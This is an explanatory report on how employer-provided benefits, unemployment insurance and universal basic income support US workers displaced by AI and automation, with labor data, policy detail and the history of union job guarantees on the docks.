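# Employer-Provided Benefits and Universal Basic Income as Support for People Whose Work Is Automated

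## The two kinds of support and the job losses they are meant for

Employer-provided benefits and a universal basic income are two ways of supporting people whose work a machine or computer program has taken over. Employer-provided benefits come with a particular job. They include health insurance, pension contributions, sometimes housing, and severance pay, which is money an employer pays to a worker it dismisses, usually based on pay and length of service. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every individual in a population, regardless of income or wealth and with no duty to work. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer no longer needs the work, not because of their own conduct. When a displaced worker's job ends, severance pay starts, and most other employer-provided benefits stop then or some time later. A UBI continues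 at the same amount because it never depended on the job.

### What counts as a basic income

The usual definition of universal basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association of researchers and campaigners. Its *About basic income* describes a periodic cash payment to all, made to individuals rather than households, without a means test or work requirement. Torry's *Basic Income* (2024) notes that this definition sets no amount and leaves open who counts as "all" and how often "periodic" is. So payments of $50 and $3,000 a month would both qualify, though only the larger would come near replacing a lost wage.

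Many schemes called "basic income", including most trials, are narrower than a universal basic income. The Stanford Basic Income Lab, in *What is Basic Income?*, reserves the term guaranteed income for regular unconditional cash that goes only to a selected group, typically people below some income threshold. This matters to displaced workers because someone who has just left a well-paid job may have too high a recorded income to qualify.

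A negative income tax is another design, and the economist Milton Friedman was its best-known advocate. The payment is largest for people with no income and shrinks as they earn more. If G is the payment to someone who earns nothing and t is the rate at which it shrinks, a person earning E receives G − tE, until the payment reaches zero at earnings of G/t. Ontario's pilot scheme offered a single person up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year, less half of anything they earned. Someone earning 10,000 dollars would have received 11,989, and the payment would have reached zero at earnings of 33,978. According to an explainer on the London School of Economics' LSE blog site, this should not be called a basic income, because the amount depended on earnings and a couple got less than two single people.

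A UBI and a negative income tax can produce the same final incomes. Suppose a state pays everyone G and taxes all earnings at the rate t. A person earning E ends up with E + G − tE, which is what the negative income tax leaves them with below the cut-off. If a tax at the same rate on earnings above the cut-off funds the negative income tax, final incomes match for everybody. Gross cost is everything the state pays out, and net cost subtracts what recipients pay back through the taxes that fund it. A UBI has a far larger gross cost, but it helps sooner after a job loss because the money is already arriving. A negative income tax payment rises only once the office that runs it learns that earnings have fallen.

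### Why American benefits come with the job

Health insurance became attached to American jobs more or less by accident. *From Loophole to Mandate* (Rhodes, 2014) puts the share of Americans with health insurance in 1940 at under 10%. In 1942 Congress imposed wartime wage controls, but the National War Labor Board did not count employer-paid premiums as wages, so firms short of workers competed for them by offering insurance. In 1954 the Internal Revenue Service ruled that the premiums were not taxable pay either, which let an employer provide a dollar's worth of coverage for less than a dollar of after-tax cost. By 1957 more than three-quarters of Americans had health insurance, the vast majority through an employer. Labor economists generally agree that firms recover nearly all the cost through lower wages. Most rich countries tie fewer benefits to jobs because their governments intervened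 earlier. Sixteen European countries had some form of compulsory national health insurance by 1920, while campaigns for it failed in 16 American states during the 1910s, when, according to Rhodes, the public had little confidence in what doctors could do.

### Three kinds of job loss

How much either kind of support helps depends on what happens to the worker after the job loss. In the mildest case, the worker finds a similar job at similar pay after some months. In an average month between 2010 and 2019, 22% of unemployed Americans found work, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). If that rate applied equally to everyone, about 47% would still be looking after three months and 23% after six. In practice, some people wait far longer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October, 7.1 million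 Americans were out of work, a little over half of them for less than 15 weeks and 27.6% for 27 weeks or more. Workers between similar jobs need temporary income, and the main public source is unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time. The share of former earnings that a payment replaces is its replacement rate.

In other cases the worker finds a worse job, and earnings stay down. Korinek and colleagues draw on earlier studies of displaced workers to put the loss at 10 to 20% of pay, concentrated among people who change occupation. Somebody who earned $60,000 and takes a 15% cut loses $9,000 a year, and unemployment insurance doesn't cover that loss once they are back at work. Wage insurance is meant for this situation. It temporarily pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. Portable benefits help when the new employer offers fewer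 benefits or none. They are held in an account that belongs to the worker, and several employers or the state can pay into it.

The most severe case is a permanent fall in the demand for human work, where machines do so much that there are not enough adequately paid jobs, however willing people are to retrain. Support meant to help people until they find a new job would be of little use to those with no job to move to. Employer-provided benefits would also reach fewer and fewer people, because fewer would have an employer. No country has been through this, so anyone arguing about it has to rely on theory and models.

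When a worker is dismissed, nobody can be sure which kind of loss they face. A gap between jobs can become a lasting pay cut after a year of failed applications, so a government that bases support on the kind of loss has to classify workers before it knows which kind theirs will be.

### How far AI displacement had gone by late 2026

There was no mass unemployment in the United States at the end of 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the November rate was 4.0%, down a tenth of a point from October. But employers shed 6,000 jobs in a month when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the rate fell only because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it leaves out displaced workers who have stopped looking. In October, 6.0 million Americans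 outside the labor force said they wanted a job.

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting workers concerns the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, tracks millions of US workers through records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 revision finds no economy-wide displacement, but it finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers their age in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers.

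Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. The 19% gap combines the two changes, so it is not the share of jobs lost. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, and little of it came from dismissals. A graduate whom no firm hires is not a displaced worker, collects no severance pay and has no employer health plan to lose, so employer-provided benefits cannot help them.

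Hiring of young people in exposed jobs seems to have slowed, but the size of the slowdown and AI's part in it are much less certain. The summary of the revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), describes the patterns as descriptive rather than causal. The gap remains when technology firms are left out, or when the analysis controls for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. However, it shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but vary with the method. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other research on the US and the UK has found similar effects on young hires. According to Brookings' *Research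 on AI and the labor market*, several of the prominent studies look for correlations between measures of AI exposure and employment records. Such correlations cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes that affected the same occupations in the same years.

Layoff announcements give a rougher picture. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tallies the cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), and blamed AI for 28% of them. Andy Challenger of the firm said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now giving that reason, as well as technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI, or 21% of the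 total (Challenger figures in CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The cuts attributed to AI equal less than 0.1% of the 163.6 million Americans in work, and total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025. The reasons are also the employers' own, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Because the figures so far are small and disputed, much of the argument over support is about what may happen next. Korinek and colleagues wrote their working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, to compare possible futures on the same basis. They say the scenarios are "not predictions" and assign them no probabilities.

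The model divides the US workforce into two groups. About 62% of workers are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which AI can affect, and the rest are in jobs such as construction and care, which it does not affect directly. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms want fewer cognitive workers. Wages in those occupations fall, but too slowly to prevent firms from laying off people they would have kept at lower pay. The laid-off workers then look for jobs, often in unfamiliar occupations, where their search is less effective. Unemployment rises by the number of jobs lost in cognitive occupations minus the number gained in other occupations.

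The scenarios differ in how much AI does and in how hard it is to change occupation. By 2030, AI is involved in 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario and does half of those without a human. In the substantial scenario it is involved in 12% and does three-quarters of those without a human, and in the extreme scenario it is involved in 30% and does nine-tenths of those without a human.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
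|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, against no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, against no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Share of income going to labor | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| GDP, against no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

For comparison, annual US unemployment peaked at just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. November's rate of 4.0% does not show which of the three scenarios is happening, because they barely differ before 2028.

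The unemployment figures depend heavily on the assumption that half the gap between the cognitive wage and its market-clearing level closes each year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 2.6%, but cognitive pay would be 42% lower than it would have been without AI. If wages barely moved, unemployment would reach 24% and pay would hold up. The same shock can therefore cause job losses, which unemployment insurance is designed to cover, or pay cuts, which it mostly doesn't cover.

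The model also leaves out the lasting pay cut of 10 to 20%, because a displaced worker who moves to another occupation immediately earns the full going wage there. Even the extreme scenario does not include a permanent fall in the demand for human work. It assumes no rapid advance in robotics, stops at 2030, and has wages outside cognitive work rising by a third. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others felt that the modest one understates what is already visible in the data.

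In the extreme scenario, total labor income in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, close to what Social Security and Medicare cost together, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. The paper lists retraining, income support, universal basic capital and UBI as possible channels without choosing among them. The gain is smaller in a variant where AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks for them, and capital is slow to expand. GDP then ends up 7.2% higher, and protecting cognitive workers' income in the same way would use up 84% of the gain.

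## What a dismissed worker loses, and when

When an American employer dismisses someone, the pay stops at once and the other losses follow over the next year and a half. In a hypothetical example, a couple with two children, aged 9 and 12, live on one salary of $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month before tax. The employer dismisses the earner on June 30, 2026, without severance pay. The example uses national averages for insurance premiums and unemployment benefits.

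### Unemployment insurance and its limits

States run unemployment insurance under federal rules, and each sets its own benefit level and time limit. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for Congress, puts the average benefit at $471 a week and the average time on benefits at 15.5 weeks in *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026). That gives the household about $2,041 a month in taxable income, a replacement rate of 41%.

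The same worker's unemployment benefits would vary widely by state. Alabama's formula gives one twenty-sixth of average pay in the two best quarters (Department of Labor, *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws*, 2025), which is $577 a week here, but the state caps the payment at $275. New York's formula also gives about $577, and the worker would receive all of it because the state raised its weekly maximum from $504 to $869 in late 2025 (Littler, *New York State Drastically Increases the Maximum Weekly Unemployment Insurance Benefit*). Alabama pays for up to 14 weeks and New York for up to 26, so this worker could collect at most $3,850 in Alabama and about $15,000 in New York.

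Most states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks. *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, a regularly updated tally by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, lists 16 states with a lower maximum, including Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee, which stop at 12 weeks. Only Massachusetts allows more than 26, with a maximum of 30. Many states with a 26-week maximum give fewer weeks to people with a limited earnings record. A federal program adds up to 13 weeks, or 20 in some states, when a state's unemployment is high, but no state met the conditions in autumn 2026.

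Many job searches last longer than these limits. At the job-finding rate of the 2010s, about half of unemployed workers would still be looking when a 12-week benefit ended, and nearly a quarter would be when a 26-week benefit ended.

Many jobless people never receive unemployment benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), the program generally excludes the self-employed and people without recent earnings. States usually turn down anyone who quit without good cause or lost the job through misconduct, and recipients must be actively looking for work. As of about early 2023, benefits reached fewer than a fifth of jobless workers in 34 states, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Unemployment Benefits Reach Fewer Than a Fifth of Jobless Workers*. A displaced worker with a steady job history is much more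 likely to receive benefits than that figure suggests, because the jobless also include new graduates, people who quit and people who have used up their weeks of benefits.

A sudden wave of claims could also delay payment. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework on AI and work, points out that many states still process claims on old computer systems that failed under the pandemic's load and took months to implement emergency extensions.

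### Keeping health insurance

Health insurance is usually the most expensive benefit to replace. The average family premium is $28,303 a year, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* by KFF, a health policy research organization. The employer pays $20,832 of this and the worker pays $7,471, or about $623 a month. Coverage ends on the last day of work or, in some plans, at the end of that month.

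A federal law, COBRA, then lets the family stay on the employer's plan for up to 18 months. The Department of Labor's *FAQs on COBRA Continuation Health Coverage for Workers* explains that the worker usually pays the whole premium, including the employer's former share, plus 2%. The family's cost rises from $623 a month to $2,406, which is more than its unemployment benefit. A single worker's cost rises from $139 a month to $833, about 41% of the average benefit. Some employers pay part of the premium in a severance package, but no law requires it.

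The family has 60 days to choose COBRA and another 45 to make the first payment. Coverage is retroactive to the day the old plan lapsed, so a healthy family can wait and sign up only if somebody falls ill. If that happens near the end of the 60 days, the back premiums come to about $4,800. The family keeps the same doctors, and money already spent toward the deductible (the amount a patient pays before the plan starts to pay) still counts. The federal law does not cover private employers with fewer than 20 workers, though many states have similar laws for them. The right also ends if the employer stops offering any health plan, so it is of little use to workers whose firm has closed.

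The main alternative is a private plan from the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. A family that loses job-based cover has 60 days to pick one, and federal tax credits lower the premium for people on modest incomes. Congress enlarged those credits in 2021 but let the increase lapse at the end of 2025. Since then, people with incomes above four times the poverty level have received no credit. Before the lapse, KFF's *ACA Insurers Are Raising Premiums by an Estimated 26%* estimated that subsidized customers' payments would rise by 114% on average.

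Many customers then switched to plans with lower premiums and higher deductibles, and others left the marketplace. The average marketplace deductible rose from $2,759 to $3,786 in a year (KFF's *The Average Marketplace Deductible Grew by About $1,000 Per Person in 2026* (2026)). Among employer plans with a deductible, the average for single cover is $1,955. Marketplace enrollment fell by nearly 3 million, or 13%, between February 2025 and February 2026 (the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *This Open Enrollment Period, ACA Marketplace Enrollees Face Higher Premiums* (2026)). Some of the people who left found other cover, but many are probably uninsured.

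The credit depends on income over the whole calendar year, which works badly for someone who loses a well-paid job partway through. A single software developer on $130,000 a year who also lost their job on June 30 would already have earned $65,000, which is above the 2026 cut-off of $62,600 for a single person. They would get no credit until January, even though their only income would be an unemployment check.

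A dismissed worker who underestimates the year's income, claims a credit and then finds a well-paid job in the autumn also has to repay some of the credit. Repayment used to be capped, for example at $375 for a single person earning $31,300. The 2025 budget law removed the caps, as Georgetown CHIR's *What to Expect for Open Enrollment, 2026 Edition* explains. The law also made permanent the repeal of a rule that let low-income people enroll outside the annual enrollment period, so missing the 60-day deadline can now mean months without insurance.

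### Medicaid and the new work rules

Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, is based on current monthly income, so it responds to a job loss much faster. Most states accept adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty level, which is about $3,800 a month for a family of four. The household's $2,041 is well below that, so the whole family would qualify, at little or no cost. The developer might not qualify, because the limit for a single person is about $1,800 a month and the average unemployment benefit exceeds it. Someone in that position has too much income this month for Medicaid and too much this year for a tax credit, so the remaining options are COBRA or a marketplace plan at full price.

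In states that have not expanded Medicaid, such as Texas and Florida, the children could probably join a public plan but their parents could not. The parents could claim a marketplace credit for 2026, because half a year's wages plus unemployment benefits put the family's income above the poverty level. If neither parent found work in 2027, their income would fall below that level and they would lose the credit too.

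From January 2027 the 2025 law also requires states to impose a work test on adults who qualify under the wider income limit, unless the federal government gives a state more time. These adults must show 80 hours a month of work, training or community service. Parents of a child aged 13 or under are exempt, which covers the household for now but would not cover the developer. A new applicant has to show the hours for at least one month before applying, so someone who lost a job last month will usually pass, while someone who has searched for half a year without such hours may not. The test therefore falls hardest on people whose unemployment insurance has already run out. Failing the test also bars a person from the marketplace tax credit.

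### Retirement savings

Retirement contributions stop with the final paycheck. In a 401(k) plan, the usual American workplace savings account, workers always keep their own contributions, but the plan can require some years of service before they keep the employer's, a condition called vesting. Federal law lets a plan withhold all of the employer's contributions until three years of service, or release them in steps from the second year to the sixth.

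If the household's employer had paid in 4% of salary, or $2,400 a year, for four years, a worker in a plan with the slower schedule would keep 60% of the $9,600 and lose $3,840. Large layoffs are an exception. When a firm dismisses about a fifth or more of the people in its plan, tax authorities generally presume that the plan has partly ended, and the affected workers then keep all of the employer's contributions. A firm that replaces a department all at once may therefore owe its workers more than one that dismisses them one by one. A worker under 55 who cashes out the account to pay bills normally owes income tax and a 10% penalty.

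For the household, the losses fall in this order:

| Date | Income | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $5,000 in pay | Employer plan, $623 a month from pay |
| July and August 2026 | About $2,041 a month in benefits | About 60 days to choose COBRA at $2,406 a month or a marketplace plan; Medicaid open at any time |
| Late September 2026 | Benefits end in states with a 12-week limit | No change |
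| End of December 2026 | Benefits end in states with a 26-week limit | No change |
| January 2027 | None unless someone finds work | Medicaid work test begins; tax credits depend on 2027 income |
| End of December 2027 | None unless someone finds work | Right to COBRA ends |

### When the benefits run out

Most households know when their unemployment insurance will end, but the families studied in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019) had not saved for it. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used anonymized records from JPMorgan Chase bank accounts and found that spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6% when the job ended, by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted, and by about 12% in the month they stopped. From this they calculated that an extra dollar spent on longer benefits does about four times as much to steady a family's spending as a dollar spent on higher ones.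 Their sample leaves out people without a bank account, who probably have even less saved.

Jesse Rothstein and Robert Valletta, in *Scraping By* (2017), used a national household survey to follow people who were still jobless when their unemployment benefits ended, after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. Over the next six months, food stamps and similar programs replaced only a small part of the lost benefits, family poverty rose substantially, and more people reported a disability. The pattern was similar across income groups, so a good salary before the layoff gave limited protection.

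### Earnings years later

Finding a new job ends the immediate crisis, but the job usually pays less. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the classic study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, used administrative records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s. It followed workers with at least six years in a job who left firms that were shrinking fast, and compared them with similar workers who stayed employed. Years later, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less per year than they otherwise would have, or $15,000 less for someone on $60,000. Their earnings had begun to slip before the layoff, and even those who found jobs at similar firms lost a good deal.

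That is more than the 10 to 20% in Korinek and colleagues' paper. It may be a high estimate, because Pennsylvania's heavy industry was collapsing and the comparison group had unusually steady careers. But it counts only earnings, so it understates the loss for a worker whose new job has no health plan.

Dismissed workers lose more when unemployment is high. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men who lost a job in a mass layoff after at least three years in it. Over the next 20 years, with later losses counted for less, the men lost 1.4 years' worth of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were dismissed, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. On a $60,000 salary, that is $84,000 or $168,000. By that measure, a layoff at the end of 2026, with unemployment at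 4.0%, belongs in the group with smaller losses, while the 11.9% unemployment of the extreme AI scenario would put it in the group with larger losses.

Most of the men in these studies lost their jobs to recessions, foreign competition or a failing firm. Nobody yet has 20 years of data on people displaced by AI, only a forecast based on workers' characteristics. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre rate occupations by how well their members could cope with a job change, using measures such as savings, age and how transferable their skills are. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most AI-exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for this ability. Another 6.1 million, many in clerical and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs. The index describes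 occupations rather than individuals, and it cannot show what a laid-off clerk will earn.

### Who had these benefits in the first place

One objection to relying on employers is that the best benefits go to people who are already well paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026) gives what shares of private-sector employees could join a health or retirement plan at work in March 2026, and what shares did.

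| Private-sector employees | Could join health plan | In health plan | Could join retirement plan | In retirement plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Lowest-paid quarter | 39% | 19% | 48% | 22% |
| Highest-paid quarter | 94% | 68% | 92% | 81% |
| Full-time | 87% | 58% | 81% | 62% |
| Part-time | 23% | 11% | 44% | 20% |
| Union | 92% | 76% | 91% | 85% |
| Non-union | 69% | 44% | 70% | 49% |
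| Workplaces with under 50 workers | 55% | 34% | 55% | 37% |
| Workplaces with 500 or more | 90% | 63% | 91% | 76% |

In the lowest-paid quarter, about four in five workers have no health insurance of their own through the job, and nearly as many have no retirement plan. Only about half of those who could join a health plan do. Price is probably one reason, since KFF found that employees at firms with many low-wage workers pay an average of 31% of a family premium, against 27% at other firms. The Bureau's wage groups are approximate because it sorts people by the average pay of their occupation. Fewer than half of the private workplaces in its sample responded.

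The workers AI is most likely to affect are also more likely to have employer benefits. In management and professional jobs, 87% of private-sector employees could join an employer health plan and 61% were in one. In service jobs, such as cleaning and food preparation, the figures were 47% and 23%. In *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) argues that AI threatens well-paid jobs with benefits, which are too rare in the US economy, and that workers who fall into ordinary jobs lose pay, benefits and a predictable income together. She proposes improving ordinary jobs through measures such as universal sick leave and government-run retirement accounts. If she is right, employer benefits matter to workers displaced by AI mainly as something they once had, because their next jobs are less likely to offer them.

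Some people whose work is automated never had job-based benefits to lose. Independent contractors, whom the Bureau's figures leave out, have no employer plan to continue under COBRA, and unemployment insurance generally excludes them. A translator who loses every client to a translation program may therefore have no job-based support, while a salaried translator at an agency who is replaced by the same program gets several kinds. New graduates, the group for which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the clearest effect of AI on employment, are in much the same position because they have no earnings record to claim on. Many can stay on a parent's health plan until they turn 26, but this helps only if the parent keeps a job that provides one.

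### What the tax exemption is worth

The tax treatment of health insurance also favors people with high incomes. Premiums paid through an employer are exempt from income and payroll taxes, so the saving depends on the worker's tax rate. If an employer paid the average family premium of $28,303 as wages instead, a worker in the 12% income tax bracket would owe about $3,400 more in income tax, and one in the 35% bracket about $9,900 more. Payroll taxes narrow the difference, because the Social Security tax stops at a pay ceiling that only high earners reach. With payroll taxes included, the exemption is worth roughly $7,700 to the lower earner and $11,000 to the higher one. Workers without an employer plan get nothing from it, and dismissed workers lose it, since they normally pay COBRA premiums from income that has already been taxed.

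Benefits that the law requires reach much further down the pay scale than the health plans and pensions that employers choose to provide, which low-paid workers often don't get. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), employers spend $1.57 an hour on required benefits, chiefly Social Security, Medicare and unemployment insurance, for workers at the 10th wage percentile and $6.16 for those at the 90th.

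### The case for employer plans

Defenders of employer plans reply that these plans share the cost of illness, which cash cannot easily do. People join a firm for the job rather than the insurance, so its health plan gets a mix of healthy and sick members. Everyone pays the same contribution for the same plan, and because the employer pays most of the premium, healthy workers have a reason to stay in. A monthly payment equal to the average single premium, about $817, would leave a healthy 25-year-old with money to spare, but it would pay for a cancer patient's treatment only if an insurer had to accept that patient on the same terms as everyone else.

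The marketplaces do require insurers to accept everyone regardless of health, and their recent trouble supports the defenders. When the larger tax credits lapsed, healthier people were more likely to leave, and those who stayed cost more to insure. Insurers proposed raising premiums by a median of 15% for 2027 and attributed about 4 percentage points of that to the lapse, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The average increase will be 13% (KFF's *What to Expect During 2027 Open Enrollment*).

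Risk pooling is also weakening in some employer plans. KFF reports that 38% of covered employees at firms with 10 to 199 workers are in level-funded plans, in which the insurer may set the price according to the health of the group. It is hard to know how much workers value their plans. At firms that offer one, 74% of eligible employees enroll, but they decide at a heavily reduced price, and some who decline are covered through a spouse. Few have had to choose between the plan and its full cost in cash before losing their job and being offered continued coverage under COBRA.

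Each Canadian province insures its residents for hospital and doctors' care whether or not they work, so laid-off workers keep that coverage. But many Canadians get prescription drug and dental insurance through their jobs, and they can lose it when they are dismissed.

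## Employers' guarantees to workers replaced by machines

An American employer that replaces a worker with a machine usually owes that worker nothing after the final paycheck. In a few industries, though, strong unions made employers promise an income to the workers they replaced. The best-known cases were in the car industry and on the docks.

### Supplemental pay in the car industry

In 1955 Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), asked Ford for a guaranteed annual wage. Ford agreed to a smaller guarantee, which the other big carmakers soon copied. It paid five cents into a trust fund for every hour its employees worked, and the fund topped up state unemployment benefits when the company laid people off. For a worker with at least a year's service, the two payments together came to 65% of take-home pay for four weeks and 60% for up to 22 more, although the company's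 part could not exceed $25 a week. By the late 1960s the union had raised the total to about 95% of take-home pay for up to a year.

These supplemental unemployment benefits covered ordinary layoffs, so they helped workers laid off during slumps and model changes as much as workers replaced by machines. The companies owed only what was in the funds. In the recession of the mid-1970s, layoffs emptied the funds at General Motors (GM) and Chrysler, leaving laid-off workers with only state benefits.

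### The bargain on the West Coast docks

In the 1950s longshoremen still moved most cargo by hand. Union rules limited the weight of each sling load and set the number of men in a gang, and some rules required longshoremen to handle the same cargo twice. In 1960 their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), gave up many of these rules for money. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which the union signed with the employers' Pacific Maritime Association, let employers bring in labor-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need, as long as they did not overwork the rest. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million.

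According to Marc Levinson's history of the shipping container, *The Box*, as quoted by Econlib, a man with 25 years' service would get $7,920 on retiring at 65, about 70 weeks' base pay, on top of his pension. Men aged 62 to 65 could leave early on $220 a month. The rest would be paid for 35 hours a week even if there was less work.

The wage guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and only when new methods, rather than a fall in trade, had cut their hours. If the money ran short, everyone's payment would shrink in proportion. The employers could also hold back up to $13,650 for each day of a strike that broke the agreement. More than a third of the members voted against the deal. One of them, the longshoreman and writer Eric Hoffer, argued that his generation had no right to sell working conditions it had inherited.

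The employers raised the money with a levy on each ton of cargo. Most shippers hardly noticed it, but Volkswagen objected because the association measured cars by volume rather than weight. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account, the levy came to $2.35 a car and raised the cost of unloading by 22.5%, compared with an average of 2.2% for other general cargo. In *Volkswagenwerk AG v. FMC* (1968), the court ruled that federal shipping regulators had to review such levies.

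The guarantee was hardly needed at first. Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended in 1966, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. The union voted to pay it out as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 men. The next agreement raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the 35-hour guarantee.

This was bad timing, because containers then spread quickly and work became scarce. In 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen began a strike that closed the ports for a total of 134 days. The settlement restored the guarantee, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975*. Fully registered workers (Class A) would get at least 36 hours' pay a week and more recent entrants (Class B) 18 hours. The employers capped their liability at $5.2 million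 a year, or about $350 for each member. In 1973 they also agreed not to shrink the registered workforce except as people left.

The arrangement has lasted. In 2002 the employers won the right to track containers with scanners, which would remove about 400 of the coast's 1,200 clerk jobs. According to Bacon's *The Barbed Wire Straitjacket*, every current clerk kept a guarantee of 40 hours a week for the rest of their career. The employers could leave the posts empty when clerks retired. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 2020* puts the guarantee for Class A workers at $1,793.60 a week. To qualify, a worker must generally have worked at least half the average hours available in their home port over the past year. In *Unparalleled Wages & Benefits for West Coast Waterfront Workers*, the association says the guarantee covers people who cannot get full-time work because of technology.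 It also puts average pay for full-time registered workers at almost $233,000 a year, so most of them probably find plenty of work.

### New York's guaranteed annual income

New York's longshoremen belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which resisted containers for longer. In 1958 its members refused to handle containers that other workers had packed away from the pier. Two years later an arbitration board ordered employers to pay 35 cents to $1 per ton of containerized cargo into a fund. After further strikes the two sides reached a broader agreement, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972). The union accepted a cut in gang size from 20 men to 18 in 1966 and 17 in 1967, and employers guaranteed each eligible man 1,600 hours' pay a year from April 1966. After another long strike,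 the guarantee rose to 2,080 hours in 1969, equal to 40 hours a week all year.

To qualify, a man needed 700 paid hours in the previous year. The plan paid him for the gap between the guarantee and the hours he had worked, less any holiday pay, vacation pay and unemployment benefit. Under the later rules, a man who worked 1,200 hours and had no deductions would receive pay for another 880. A man lost eight hours' pay for each day he failed to report or refused a job.

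The employers disagreed over who should pay. They had divided the cost of benefits according to the hours of labor each firm used, so firms still loading ships by hand paid more and more while the container lines, which had caused the loss of work, paid less. Members of the New York Shipping Association, the employers' body, therefore voted 58 to 3 to charge partly by the ton. Several carriers and shippers sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the new formula, with the regulators' changes, in *Transamerican Trailer Transport Inc v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1974).

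Meanwhile the number of registered men fell from over 35,000 in 1954 to 21,600 in 1970 and about 8,000 in 1989, and those 8,000 moved 50 percent more cargo than the 35,000 had, according to Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2000). Incomes held up for those who stayed. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor reported in its *Annual Report 1979-1980* (1980) that 11,065 longshoremen and cargo checkers earned an average of $24,029, including guarantee pay, when the median American household income was about $16,500. The commission did not separate guarantee pay from wages, so its figures cannot show what the guarantee cost.

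Some men hardly worked. The rules required them to go to a hiring center in the morning, and if nobody needed them they went home on full pay. Time's *More pay for little or no work?* complained that they could watch television or take a second job. The commission took away one man's registration for sending a friend to report in his place. DiFazio's *Working Class Community of Informal Resistance* (1981) describes how senior Brooklyn longshoremen who drew a full annual salary but rarely worked kept up a working-class community without the workplace. Few Americans have come closer to a lasting income without work, although their pay depended on seniority and on showing up.

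Other ports could not match New York's guarantee. Philadelphia employers initially guaranteed 1,300 hours, and Boston excluded anyone hired after October 1, 1968. According to Crenshaw's *Interpretation No. 248*, a legal opinion written for North Carolina's unemployment office, a 1973 plan further south guaranteed 1,000 hours, worth at most $5,550 a year.

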